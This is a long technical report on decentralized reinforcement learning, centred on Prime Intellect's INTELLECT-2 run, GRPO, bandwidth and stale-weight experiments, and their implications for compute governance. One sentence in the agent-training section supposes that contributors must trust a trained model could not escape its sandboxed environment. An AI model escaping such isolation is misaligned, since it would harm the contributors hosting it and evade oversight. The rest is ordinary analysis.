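# Decentralized reinforcement learning on untrusted computers and what it means for compute governance

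## What decentralized reinforcement learning is and what compute oversight assumes

Decentralized reinforcement learning is a way of training AI language models on computers that belong to many unconnected parties and communicate over the internet. The model attempts tasks on those computers, software scores the attempts, and a training machine uses the scores to adjust the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known run, in which the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way in 2025.

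Decentralized reinforcement learning interests governments because many plans for overseeing AI development assume that serious training happens in a few very large data centers full of specialized chips. "Compute" means computing power, and "compute governance" means overseeing AI by controlling computing power or knowing where it is.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Most language models go through two phases of training. In pretraining, usually the larger phase, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are slightly better.

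Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and starts from a trained model, called the base model. The developers supply tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, instead of text to predict. The model writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and a program scores it. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This phase can improve the model a lot. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training a pretrained model without human-written solutions to imitate, rewarding it only for correct final answers in a fixed format. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

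The two phases place very different demands on the network between machines. In pretraining, every round of predictions comes with a weight update, and machines that share the work have to exchange their updates. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch of text takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange over the public internet takes 60, so the chips spend 6.25% of the time computing and the rest waiting. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the waiting by training copies of the model separately for many steps before synchronizing them. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips in the same example compute more than 97% of the time.

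Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between machines to begin with, because the model generates a lot of text for each update. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward passes (running the model) to backward passes (working out an update) at 1 to 1 in pretraining, and suggest that it can easily reach 1000 to 1 in reinforcement learning. The second ratio overstates generation's share of the computing work, because generating text takes a forward pass for every token, while one backward pass covers a whole rollout. Still, much of the work is generation, and a machine that can hold the model can generate rollouts without constant contact with other machines.

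### One step, with four answers

DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2 both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). (The "policy" is the model being trained, and the policy weights are its current parameters.) An older method, PPO, also trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the score an answer should get. GRPO drops this network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the estimate. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

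Suppose the group has four answers and the question is 17 × 24. Two rollouts end in 408, which is right, and two end in something else. A checking program scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm then computes what is called the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The average is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if it is calculated by dividing by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. So each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The trainer applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, which makes the two right answers more likely next time and the two wrong ones less likely.

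The trainer deliberately limits how much each update changes the model. For each token, it takes the ratio between the token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones, and caps how much that ratio can affect the update. Prime Intellect used a setting of 0.2, so if a token in a right answer starts at a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. An extra penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

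That ratio matters for slow networks. GRPO's formula already includes both the version of the model that generated the answers and the version being trained. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, engineers let the first lag one or more steps behind the second, so distant machines can keep generating rollouts with outdated weights while training continues.

Other groups of four come out like this:

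| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one of the method's biases is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A right answer therefore counts for more when it is the only right answer to a question than when it is one of two.

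When all four scores are the same, each equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).) Zero advantage means zero gradient, and the gradient is what the trainer uses to decide which way to move the weights. The model therefore learns nothing about the task from the group, even if all four answers are perfect, because GRPO only compares each answer with the others in its group. Jaghouar and colleagues note that the side terms, such as the penalty for straying from the reference copy, still act on such a group, but those carry no information about the task.

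This happens often. A model that gets a question right nine times in ten will produce a uniform group of four about two times in three. The usual remedy, which *DAPO* (2025) calls dynamic sampling, is to discard uniform groups and generate more until the batch is full of mixed ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model that solves a question with probability p needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts when the model succeeds half the time, about 10 when it succeeds one time in ten, and about 100 when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

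All this discarded text is waste for a laboratory with its own cluster, but it is useful for a run on borrowed machines because, as Jaghouar and colleagues point out, the more generation each update requires, the more work there is to hand out to contributors.

### Who does what in a run

An inference worker is a machine that only runs the model and writes rollouts. It downloads the current policy weights, generates answers to the tasks it receives, and uploads those answers. The trainer, which may be one machine or a cluster, collects scored rollouts, computes the update, and sends out new weights.

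A checker, or validator, sits between the two. Strangers who earn something for each rollout have reason to cheat. They could run a smaller, cheaper model than they claim, cut answers short, or pick easy tasks. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer and validators were trusted machines, and only the inference workers came from outside. Participation as a worker was permissionless, meaning anyone with suitable hardware could join without vetting.

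Training and inference need different hardware. A trainer has to hold the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running statistics, spread over chips that exchange data constantly, so it still looks like a conventional cluster. An inference worker only has to fit the model in memory. Kryś and colleagues say a single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run models as large as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter that model would not fit, so they must mean a compressed version. Prime Intellect's checks are designed to catch contributors who substitute a compressed model for the one they were given, so a contributor with this machine would fail them unless the organizers had distributed the compressed version themselves.

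Kryś and colleagues also say that workers send only rollouts and scores, never gradients. That is true of uploads, but workers must also periodically download a fresh copy of the weights, which is about 62 gigabytes for a model of INTELLECT-2's size.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing "distributed" from "decentralized" training, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In distributed training, as they define it, one central entity coordinates a run across several physically distant pools of compute. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across multiple data centers. Developers do this mostly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households. Decentralized training uses compute that a community provides and has no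 central coordinating entity. Its backers' motives are partly political, since they want models that no large company owns.

Read literally, the second half of that definition excludes every training protocol that existed by mid-2025. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that none was fully decentralized, because each either synchronized the model through a single server or relied on an organization to assign the work and keep track of the machines. INTELLECT-2 was not fully decentralized either. Prime Intellect ran the trainer, and the software that invited workers and assigned their tasks was centralized, which Jaghouar and colleagues list as a limitation they hope to remove.

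These runs differ from others in who owns the hardware. On the looser and more useful definition, training is decentralized when many independent parties own the machines and connect them over the internet, regardless of who coordinates the effort. The stricter condition still matters for oversight, because a regulator can contact whoever operates the trainer. There might be no such operator in a true peer-to-peer network, where the participants' machines coordinate among themselves.

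### Why compute became a point of control

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for regulating AI through compute. They argue that compute matters because using more of it kept producing more capable models, so developers kept paying for more. The amount used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. They also argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms.

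Compute is detectable because the supercomputers that train leading models contain tens of thousands of chips, and the data centers that house them need permits, cooling and a large grid connection. One cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. They concede that satellite images don't show what a data center's computers are doing, and that most large data centers are mainly used for other things. A single server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and can't be spotted in satellite images.

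Compute is also excludable. People must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever physically holds the chip can cut the user off. No one can cut off access to published data and code this way, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

Compute is also quantifiable, in two senses that Sastry and colleagues distinguish in a footnote. The first is the capacity of a cluster, which an inspector can establish by visiting it, counting the chips and looking up their speed. The second is the amount of computation that went into a particular model, and measuring that depends on someone having kept records.

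Last, few companies make the necessary hardware. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips. The lithography machines it depends on come from one Dutch firm, ASML, and Nvidia's share of data-center graphics chips was above 90%. Decentralized training threatens this property least, because it concerns how chips are made rather than where they are used. Kryś and colleagues think decentralization undermines other parts of compute oversight, but they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

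Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four counts and rate no other input "high" on any. They also rate the trained model itself, and give it "low" for detectability and quantifiability. Those low ratings matter here because reinforcement learning starts from a trained model. If a company has published a base model's weights, most of the computation has typically already happened in the kind of large facility that an authority could have watched, and a later run on scattered machines need not repeat any of it.

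Three policy instruments rely on these properties. In large data center monitoring, owners report where big clusters are and how much computing power they hold, or authorities find this out themselves. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, require cloud providers to verify who is renting large amounts of compute. Compute thresholds attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training compute.

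An American executive order of October 2023 drew on all three. Sastry and colleagues write as if the order would last, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, to show that no individual or university laboratory would ever come near the threshold. But they calculated that figure for GPT-4, which used a fifth as much compute. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would cost around $520 million, which strengthens their point.

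Their first guardrail against abuse is to exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips produced in 2022, so the exemption covers nearly all of them. This is reasonable as long as the exempted machines cannot be used together for anything important.

Sastry and colleagues warned in February 2024 that decentralized training might undermine detectability. They accepted that nothing fundamental prevents people from linking large numbers of gaming chips to train a model, but they considered massively decentralized training technically infeasible at the time. It is debatable whether the INTELLECT-2 report, which appeared fifteen months later, disproves them, because Prime Intellect used strangers' computers only to generate rollouts, updated the weights on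 a trusted cluster, and began with a model that others had already trained.

Both groups of researchers also argue that a run small enough to escape oversight may be too small to do harm. As long as more compute produces more capability, they expect the most advanced models to come from a few companies with enormous clusters, which could adopt any trick that the decentralized projects discover. But Sastry and colleagues give a counterexample in which researchers used $200 and one graphics chip to strip the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose weights were public. That job was not decentralized, and no threshold or customer check could have caught it.

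Much computing has always escaped inspectors' notice, so it is not enough to show that a run on strangers' computers would too. The evidence has to show which of these assumptions decentralized reinforcement learning newly breaks, and at what scale.

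## Controlled experiments on slow networks and outdated weights

Compute oversight depends partly on the idea that serious training needs the fast internal network of a large data center. Simple arithmetic supports this for pretraining. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on machines that exchange data at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical household upload speed.

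### The bandwidth arithmetic

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, assumes the plainest way of sharing the work. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of each batch of text. The machines then pool their gradients before any of them can start the next batch. Each machine sends one 32-bit number per parameter and receives one back, so a single exchange takes

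2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 235,000 updates in batches of 63 million tokens. If each update required an eight-day exchange, the exchanges would take a little over 5,000 years. By the same method, the largest model that could synchronize within ten minutes would have only about 600 million parameters.

In reinforcement learning, an inference worker needs the policy weights but never handles gradients. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes. Downloading it at 500 Mbps takes about 17 minutes, and the worker can keep generating rollouts with its old weights during the download.

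Besides covering a different type of training, the second calculation uses a model 21 times smaller and a link eight times faster. But at 500 Mbps the pretraining run would still take more than 600 years. For the same model at the same speed, one weight download is four times faster than one gradient exchange, because the data travels one way instead of two and takes 16 bits per parameter instead of 32. The rest of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from needing fewer transfers and not having to wait for them. The longest reinforcement learning run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) had 7,400 steps, about a thirtieth of DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 updates. The workers' uploads are also small, since a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token.

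The advantage shrinks as models grow, because download time rises in proportion to the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Download at 500 Mbps | Download at 60 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 17 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 671 billion | 1.3 TB | 6 hours | 2.1 days |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 8.9 hours | 3.1 days |

How outdated the workers' weights become depends on how the download time compares with the time the trainer needs for one step. In INTELLECT-2, a step took a little over 20 minutes, so a 17-minute download fits within it. With a trillion parameters, the trainer would finish about 24 steps of that length before the new weights arrived. A model that large would make each step longer, which would lower that number, but anyone who could afford to train it would probably also buy a bigger trainer. Mixture-of-experts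 models make the problem worse. They need less computation per token because they use only some of their weights for each one, but workers still have to download every weight.

### DiLoCo, the counterpart for pretraining

DiLoCo also reduces the communication needed for pretraining by letting copies of the model train separately between rare exchanges. At each exchange, every site sends out the total change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. Software averages the changes from all sites and applies the result to a shared copy, from which every site continues. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of performance.

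Dividing 5,000 years by 500 gives ten years. Some versions also send 4 bits per number instead of 32, which would cut the total to a little over one year. Epoch AI cautions that many of these savings have not been tested at scale or in combination.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more sites join. Going from one site to eight has the same effect on the final model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one. Each site also needs as much memory as a trainer, so most home computers could not serve as sites for a large model.

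### How outdated the weights can be

A worker that never waits for new weights sometimes runs old ones. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that a short delay does little harm, because a slightly outdated model can still find correct solutions and the trainer can still learn from them.

Before starting INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect tested the effect of outdated weights on a small model. It repeated DeepScaleR, an existing synchronous run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a context limit of 2,048 tokens. It then ran the same training asynchronously with increasing delays. Even when the rollouts came from weights four steps old, the reward rose along the same curve as in the synchronous run. Prime Intellect chose a two-step delay for INTELLECT-2 and says longer delays need further study.

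Larger models have since been trained with longer delays in ordinary clusters, where asynchrony serves a different purpose, which is to keep chips from sitting idle. In a synchronous run, all the chips wait for the longest answer in the batch before training can start. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lets the workers generate continuously and limits the age of the rollouts in each batch by refusing new generation requests once the workers get too far ahead of the trainer.

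Fu and colleagues also changed the training formula. Suppose an outdated worker wrote a token that it gave a 10% probability, and the model now gives it 15%. The usual formula caps the change at 20%, so a right answer containing the token can no longer raise its probability once it reaches 12%. Their formula measures the cap from a recent version of the model, so the probability can rise from 15% to 18%. It also multiplies the token's weight in the update by 15/10, because the outdated worker produced the token less often than the recent model would have. Prime Intellect's trainer also measured the cap from recent weights but left out the multiplication, so it treated outdated rollouts as if the current model had written them.

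Fu and colleagues used this formula to train models of up to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming. They report that training was up to 2.77 times as fast as in synchronous systems with the same number of chips, and that final performance was as good or better.

Khatri and colleagues tested delay as part of a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Their software pauses the trainer whenever it gets a set number of steps ahead of the workers. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a limit of eight steps worked best. With that limit, runs of more than 7,000 steps stayed stable on both this model and Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. But much of the text came from newer weights than the limit required, because their cluster sent new weights to the workers right after each update and the workers switched to them in the middle of an answer. Over a slow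 connection, most rollouts would be close to the limit.

Other experiments found that similar delays hurt training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports the first 400 training steps of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, under different limits on staleness. The model learned more slowly early on as the limit rose, most clearly at a limit of eight. This is compatible with the result of Khatri and colleagues, who measured progress per hour of chip time and so included the time asynchrony saves by reducing waiting.

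*GAC* (2026) tests several model families on seven reasoning benchmarks. GRPO lost substantial accuracy at a delay of 16 and collapsed completely at 32. The paper proposes a correction based on how closely successive gradients align. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% at a delay of 16, compared with 53.8% with no delay, while other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower.

### Why no single number marks the limit

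Counting steps does not show how far the model has moved, because a trainer with a higher learning rate changes the weights more in each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both factors. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO without any correction for delay, and sent new weights to the workers only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Both models gave the same results:

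| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | stable |
| 32 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | collapse at 320 |

Each entry gives the update at which the reward suddenly dropped. Doubling the interval between refreshes roughly halves the highest safe learning rate, so a run can stay stable with older weights if its learning rate is lower. At an interval of 32 updates, a run with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern at an interval of 16: it collapsed at the three higher learning rates but did not collapse in about 800 updates at 10⁻⁷.

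The runs that collapsed often improved first. At a low learning rate, the improvement can last for hundreds of updates, so a rising reward curve is weak evidence that a setting is safe. Likewise, the matching curve in Prime Intellect's 1.5-billion-parameter test shows only that nothing had gone wrong by the time the test ended. Most of the Llama settings had only one run each, though three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter model at the longest interval gave identical results.

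INTELLECT-2 seems to have operated well beyond this boundary, yet the model's reward kept rising. Song and colleagues express the limit as the average delay multiplied by the learning rate, and in their longest-interval runs it was between about 1.2 and 1.6 millionths. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per step and trained on rollouts two steps old, so its delay ranged from 16 to 23 updates. Multiplying the average delay by its learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ gives about 5.9 millionths, roughly four times the limit.

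One likely reason is that Prime Intellect did not use plain GRPO. Besides measuring the cap from recent weights, Jaghouar and colleagues limited how strongly a wrong answer could push the model away and kept the gradients very small. Song and colleagues also say the constants depend on the model and the set-up. Still, in all their ablation runs, Jaghouar and colleagues saw rising randomness in the model's output after about 150 steps, followed by collapse. They found that the underlying instabilities got worse with model size, but they do not say how much the delay contributed.

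Differences between machines add to the mismatch. Software for generating text and software for training compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and GRPO uses these probabilities directly in its ratio. Khatri and colleagues found that doing the model's final calculation in 32-bit precision in both generation and training raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate from 52% to 61%. *RLAX* (2025) reports an experiment on QwQ-32B, the base model of INTELLECT-2, in which recomputing the probabilities cut large mismatches by more than half. Prime Intellect also recomputed them on its own cluster, because the workers' probabilities were not numerically stable. Accepting many kinds of hardware therefore creates extra work for the trainer. *RLAX* also warns that the effect of a delay limit varies with the workload, so developers need trial runs before committing to one.

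### Sending only the weights that changed

A trainer can shorten the delay by sending less data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights in a worker's copy of a model are exactly the same before and after a training step.

The reason is rounding. The trainer stores each weight in 32 bits, but the workers use a 16-bit format called BF16, which holds only two or three significant digits. Near 0.1, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.0005 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by about that same amount. A weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval therefore needs around 80 updates in the same direction before the worker's copy changes. In the meantime, the trainer's 32-bit copy accumulates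 the small changes.

Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSESync, compares the rounded weights before and after each step and sends only the new values and their positions. The worker ends up with exactly the same model as after a full download. They measured the share of rounded weights that stayed unchanged in models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This share stayed above 98% over eight steps, and long delays between refreshes barely reduced it.

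They also used the method in live training over the public internet, with one 7-billion-parameter model for maths and another for programming. The average upload was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, about 130 times smaller. They estimate that a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and a transfer every 50 seconds needs a link of 20 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90% of the time if it sends full copies. With patches, it needs 0.2 gigabits per second, which many home connections can reach.

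If a hundredfold saving held for a model with a trillion parameters, the update would shrink from 2 terabytes to 20 gigabytes and take about five minutes to send at 500 Mbps. That would remove most of the disadvantage of large models, but the estimate extrapolates from tests on models less than a hundredth as large. A new contributor would still need to download the full model once, which would take nearly nine hours at that speed.

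The saving also depends on a low learning rate, which should leave more weights unchanged after rounding. Low rates also help keep a run from failing when it uses outdated weights, but they slow learning.

Other groups have developed the same idea. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) presents another lossless method and claims about 100 times less communication. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes SparrowRL, a system that sends changed weights to workers over wide-area networks. The paper also points out that a small transfer does not remove all the overhead, since PULSESync has to keep the previous copy of the model to find which weights changed.

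In a second method, PULSELoCo, Miahi and Belilovsky also split the training among four trainers. Each trainer made several updates on its own, and then the trainers exchanged only the changes large enough to show up after rounding. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange, compared with 30.5 for ordinary DiLoCo, and the models learned equally well. But training stayed stable with at most eight updates between exchanges for the Qwen models and four for Llama, far fewer than the 500 that DiLoCo allows in pretraining. With longer intervals, the rollouts became too outdated to train on.

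These experiments show that developers can divide the trainer, at least among four machines and for small models. This matters for oversight because the trainer is the part of a run that most resembles a conventional cluster.

### Why generation takes most of the machine time

Generating text requires less arithmetic than learning from it. Epoch AI notes that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. The worker makes one forward pass for each token. The trainer then makes another with up-to-date weights, followed by a backward pass. If the trainer uses every rollout, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

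Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory again for each one. A chip roughly like an Nvidia H100 reads 3 terabytes per second and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The trainer avoids this problem because it already has the complete answer and can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

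Workers can use a chip more efficiently by writing many answers at once, because one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each answer needs its own memory, which grows with the length of the text. Fu and colleagues point out that if developers spread a fixed number of answers over more chips, each chip has fewer to write, and adding chips eventually stops helping. For this reason, a large pool of small machines is likely to use its chips inefficiently. That may not matter much to contributors whose machines would otherwise sit idle.

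Discarded rollouts raise the cost further, because on hard questions the workers may have to generate many groups to get one with mixed scores. With 16 answers per group, the numbers are:

| Model's success rate | Groups with mixed scores | Groups generated per useful group | Generation operations per training operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost all | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
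| 1% | 15% | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 | 21 |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, generation needs 21 times as many operations as training, and the memory problem also makes each generation operation slower.

Developers try to avoid questions that hard. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of maths problems, its reward barely improved. It rose significantly once they kept only problems that the model had solved between one and four times in eight attempts. Khatri and colleagues filtered out easy questions, permanently removing any that the model answered correctly at least 90% of the time. The workers in INTELLECT-2 did roughly four times as much computation as the trainer, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share to grow as models take on harder tasks. The size of that growth depends largely on how well developers can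 choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

### What small-model tests leave open about agents

Nearly all these experiments used maths problems or short programming exercises, which a model answers in one piece of text. Developers also train agents, models that carry out a task over many turns by running programs, browsing websites or using other tools. Miahi and Belilovsky leave such tasks to future work, as do Khatri and colleagues. Others have started on them, and *SPO++* (2026) proposes a training method specifically for asynchronous agents. But results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token limit are weak evidence of how a large agent would fare on a pool of distant machines.

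One difference is that a long task causes delay however fast the network is. If an agent works for four hours and the trainer finishes a step every 20 minutes, the weights the agent started with are 12 steps old when the task ends. At eight updates per step, that is 96 updates, three times the delay at which uncorrected GRPO collapsed in *GAC*.

Workers can reduce this by switching to new weights partway through a task, as in *AReaL*. They then have to reprocess all the text so far, which takes longer as the task goes on, and over a slow link the new weights may arrive too late to help much. Fu and colleagues show mathematically that their formula can handle a rollout written by several versions of the model, but warn that outdated data could be a more severe problem for long rollouts.

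Long answers are more likely to be outdated, because they are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. *DORA* (2026) examines logs of more than 365,000 answers across three training modes, one of them synchronous. Answers that were one version out of date had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for fresh ones. For questions of similar difficulty, outdated answers were right just as often as fresh ones, but this does not show that a model trained on them would be equally good.

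A developer may most want to keep the long answers. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but eventually produced a better model. A pool that rejects rollouts from old weights, as INTELLECT-2 typically did, would mostly discard rollouts from its longest tasks. Slow machines, which are best suited to short maths problems, would lose even more of these rollouts and could end up contributing little to the training of agents.

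Training an agent also requires an environment for it to act in. In INTELLECT-2, workers ran code the model wrote on their own machines, inside a restricted environment. Jaghouar and colleagues consider this sufficient for simple algorithmic exercises but say that tasks requiring file system access will need stronger isolation. For those tasks, contributors would have to run a realistic software environment alongside the model and trust that the model could not escape it.

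## Training runs carried out on pooled hardware

Nearly all the experiments described so far ran on machines that one group of researchers controlled. INTELLECT-2 is the main test of the same methods on other people's computers. Prime Intellect carried out several training runs for it over two weeks in the spring of 2025. The base model was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Prime Intellect announced the new model on May 11 in *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025).

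### What the model had to learn

The training set contained 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming exercises. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program that passed only some of its tests also earned 0, because partial credit could have rewarded the model for memorizing the public test cases.

Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks. Each prompt therefore named a target length in tokens, and the score fell as the answer departed from it:

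total score = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer that missed its target length by 1,000 tokens earned a reward of 0.7. Jaghouar and colleagues report two main runs, one with targets of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and one with targets of 2,000 to 10,000.

### One step of the run

A step begins when the trainer releases new policy weights, a 62-gigabyte file. The trainer cuts the file into pieces and streams them to relay servers, and workers start downloading before a relay has the whole file. Each worker picks relays at random, favoring those that have served it well, because the fastest relay would clog if every worker chose it. After putting the pieces together, the worker computes a checksum and compares it with the trainer's. If they differ, it discards the file and waits for the next version, since a second download would probably finish too late to be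 useful.

The worker then checks a central counter to see which step still needs rollouts. A formula picks the questions based on the worker's address, the step number and the number of files the worker has already submitted for that step. Contributors therefore can't choose easy questions, and a validator can repeat the calculation to check that they used the assigned ones. The worker generates 16 answers to each question and scores them on its own machine. It also uses a method called TOPLOC to record a fingerprint of the model's internal values, so that a validator can later check which model it ran. Recording the fingerprint slows generation by about 1%.

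When a worker uploads a file of rollouts, an entry on a shared ledger alerts the validators. They check random samples of the data and usually finish within a minute. If a file fails, the system penalizes the worker and removes it from the pool. The trainer collects 4,096 accepted rollouts, made up of 16 answers to each of 256 questions, and requests more if there are too many questions for which all 16 answers received the same score. It then makes eight updates with 512 rollouts each and releases the next weights.

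Jaghouar and colleagues give these average times:

| Stage | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to all workers | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| From the end of the broadcast to a full, verified batch | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Trainer's work on one batch | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

A full batch was therefore ready 36 minutes after the trainer released the weights in the short run, and 43 minutes after in the long run. In that time the trainer could complete another one and a half to two steps, so the rollouts were about two steps old when it used them. Neither side had to wait long for the other. Jaghouar and colleagues report nearly perfect overlap even in the long run, where a batch took 29 minutes and the trainer needed only 21. This is possible because the 29 minutes include the wait for the first answers, which workers already busy with the next batch don't have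 to repeat.

The 14-minute broadcast corresponds to an average speed of about 590 Mbps. A contributor with a 100 Mbps connection would have needed 83 minutes to download each copy, nearly four trainer steps, and most of the resulting rollouts would have been too old. Anyone could participate, but in practice the run favored people with very fast connections.

Jaghouar and colleagues measured the workers' computation at 4.5 times the trainer's, which they round to four times in their discussion. This ratio is hard to reconcile with a count of arithmetic operations. Learning from a rollout takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so the workers would have had to write more than 13 rollouts for each one the trainer used. That is possible, but the figure makes more sense as a comparison of hardware capacity. Compute thresholds count operations, so the workers' share under them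 might be much smaller.

### How little the run added

Prime Intellect tested the finished model on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
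| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Almost all of INTELLECT-2's ability came from its base model, QwQ-32B. Its largest gain over that model, on AIME 2024, amounts to two thirds of one problem out of 30. Prime Intellect gives no margins of error. It also told INTELLECT-2 to think for 10,000 tokens but gave QwQ-32B the default prompt, which could account for part of such small differences.

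The choice of starting model affected AIME 2024 scores more than the decentralized run did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model as QwQ-32B, scored 69.9, or 6.7 points below QwQ-32B. That gap is three times the gain from the decentralized run.

Prime Intellect found it difficult to get large improvements beyond the training tasks from QwQ-32B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The company suggests that a newer base model or better tasks would help. Jaghouar and colleagues also found QwQ-32B less stable in training than the related DeepSeek model, and suspect that the earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. They attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on maths and programming.

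The model's scores on the training tasks rose clearly in both runs, but it did not learn to control the length of its answers. Jaghouar and colleagues write in the model card that the run was too short for that, and they recommend always asking for 10,000 tokens.
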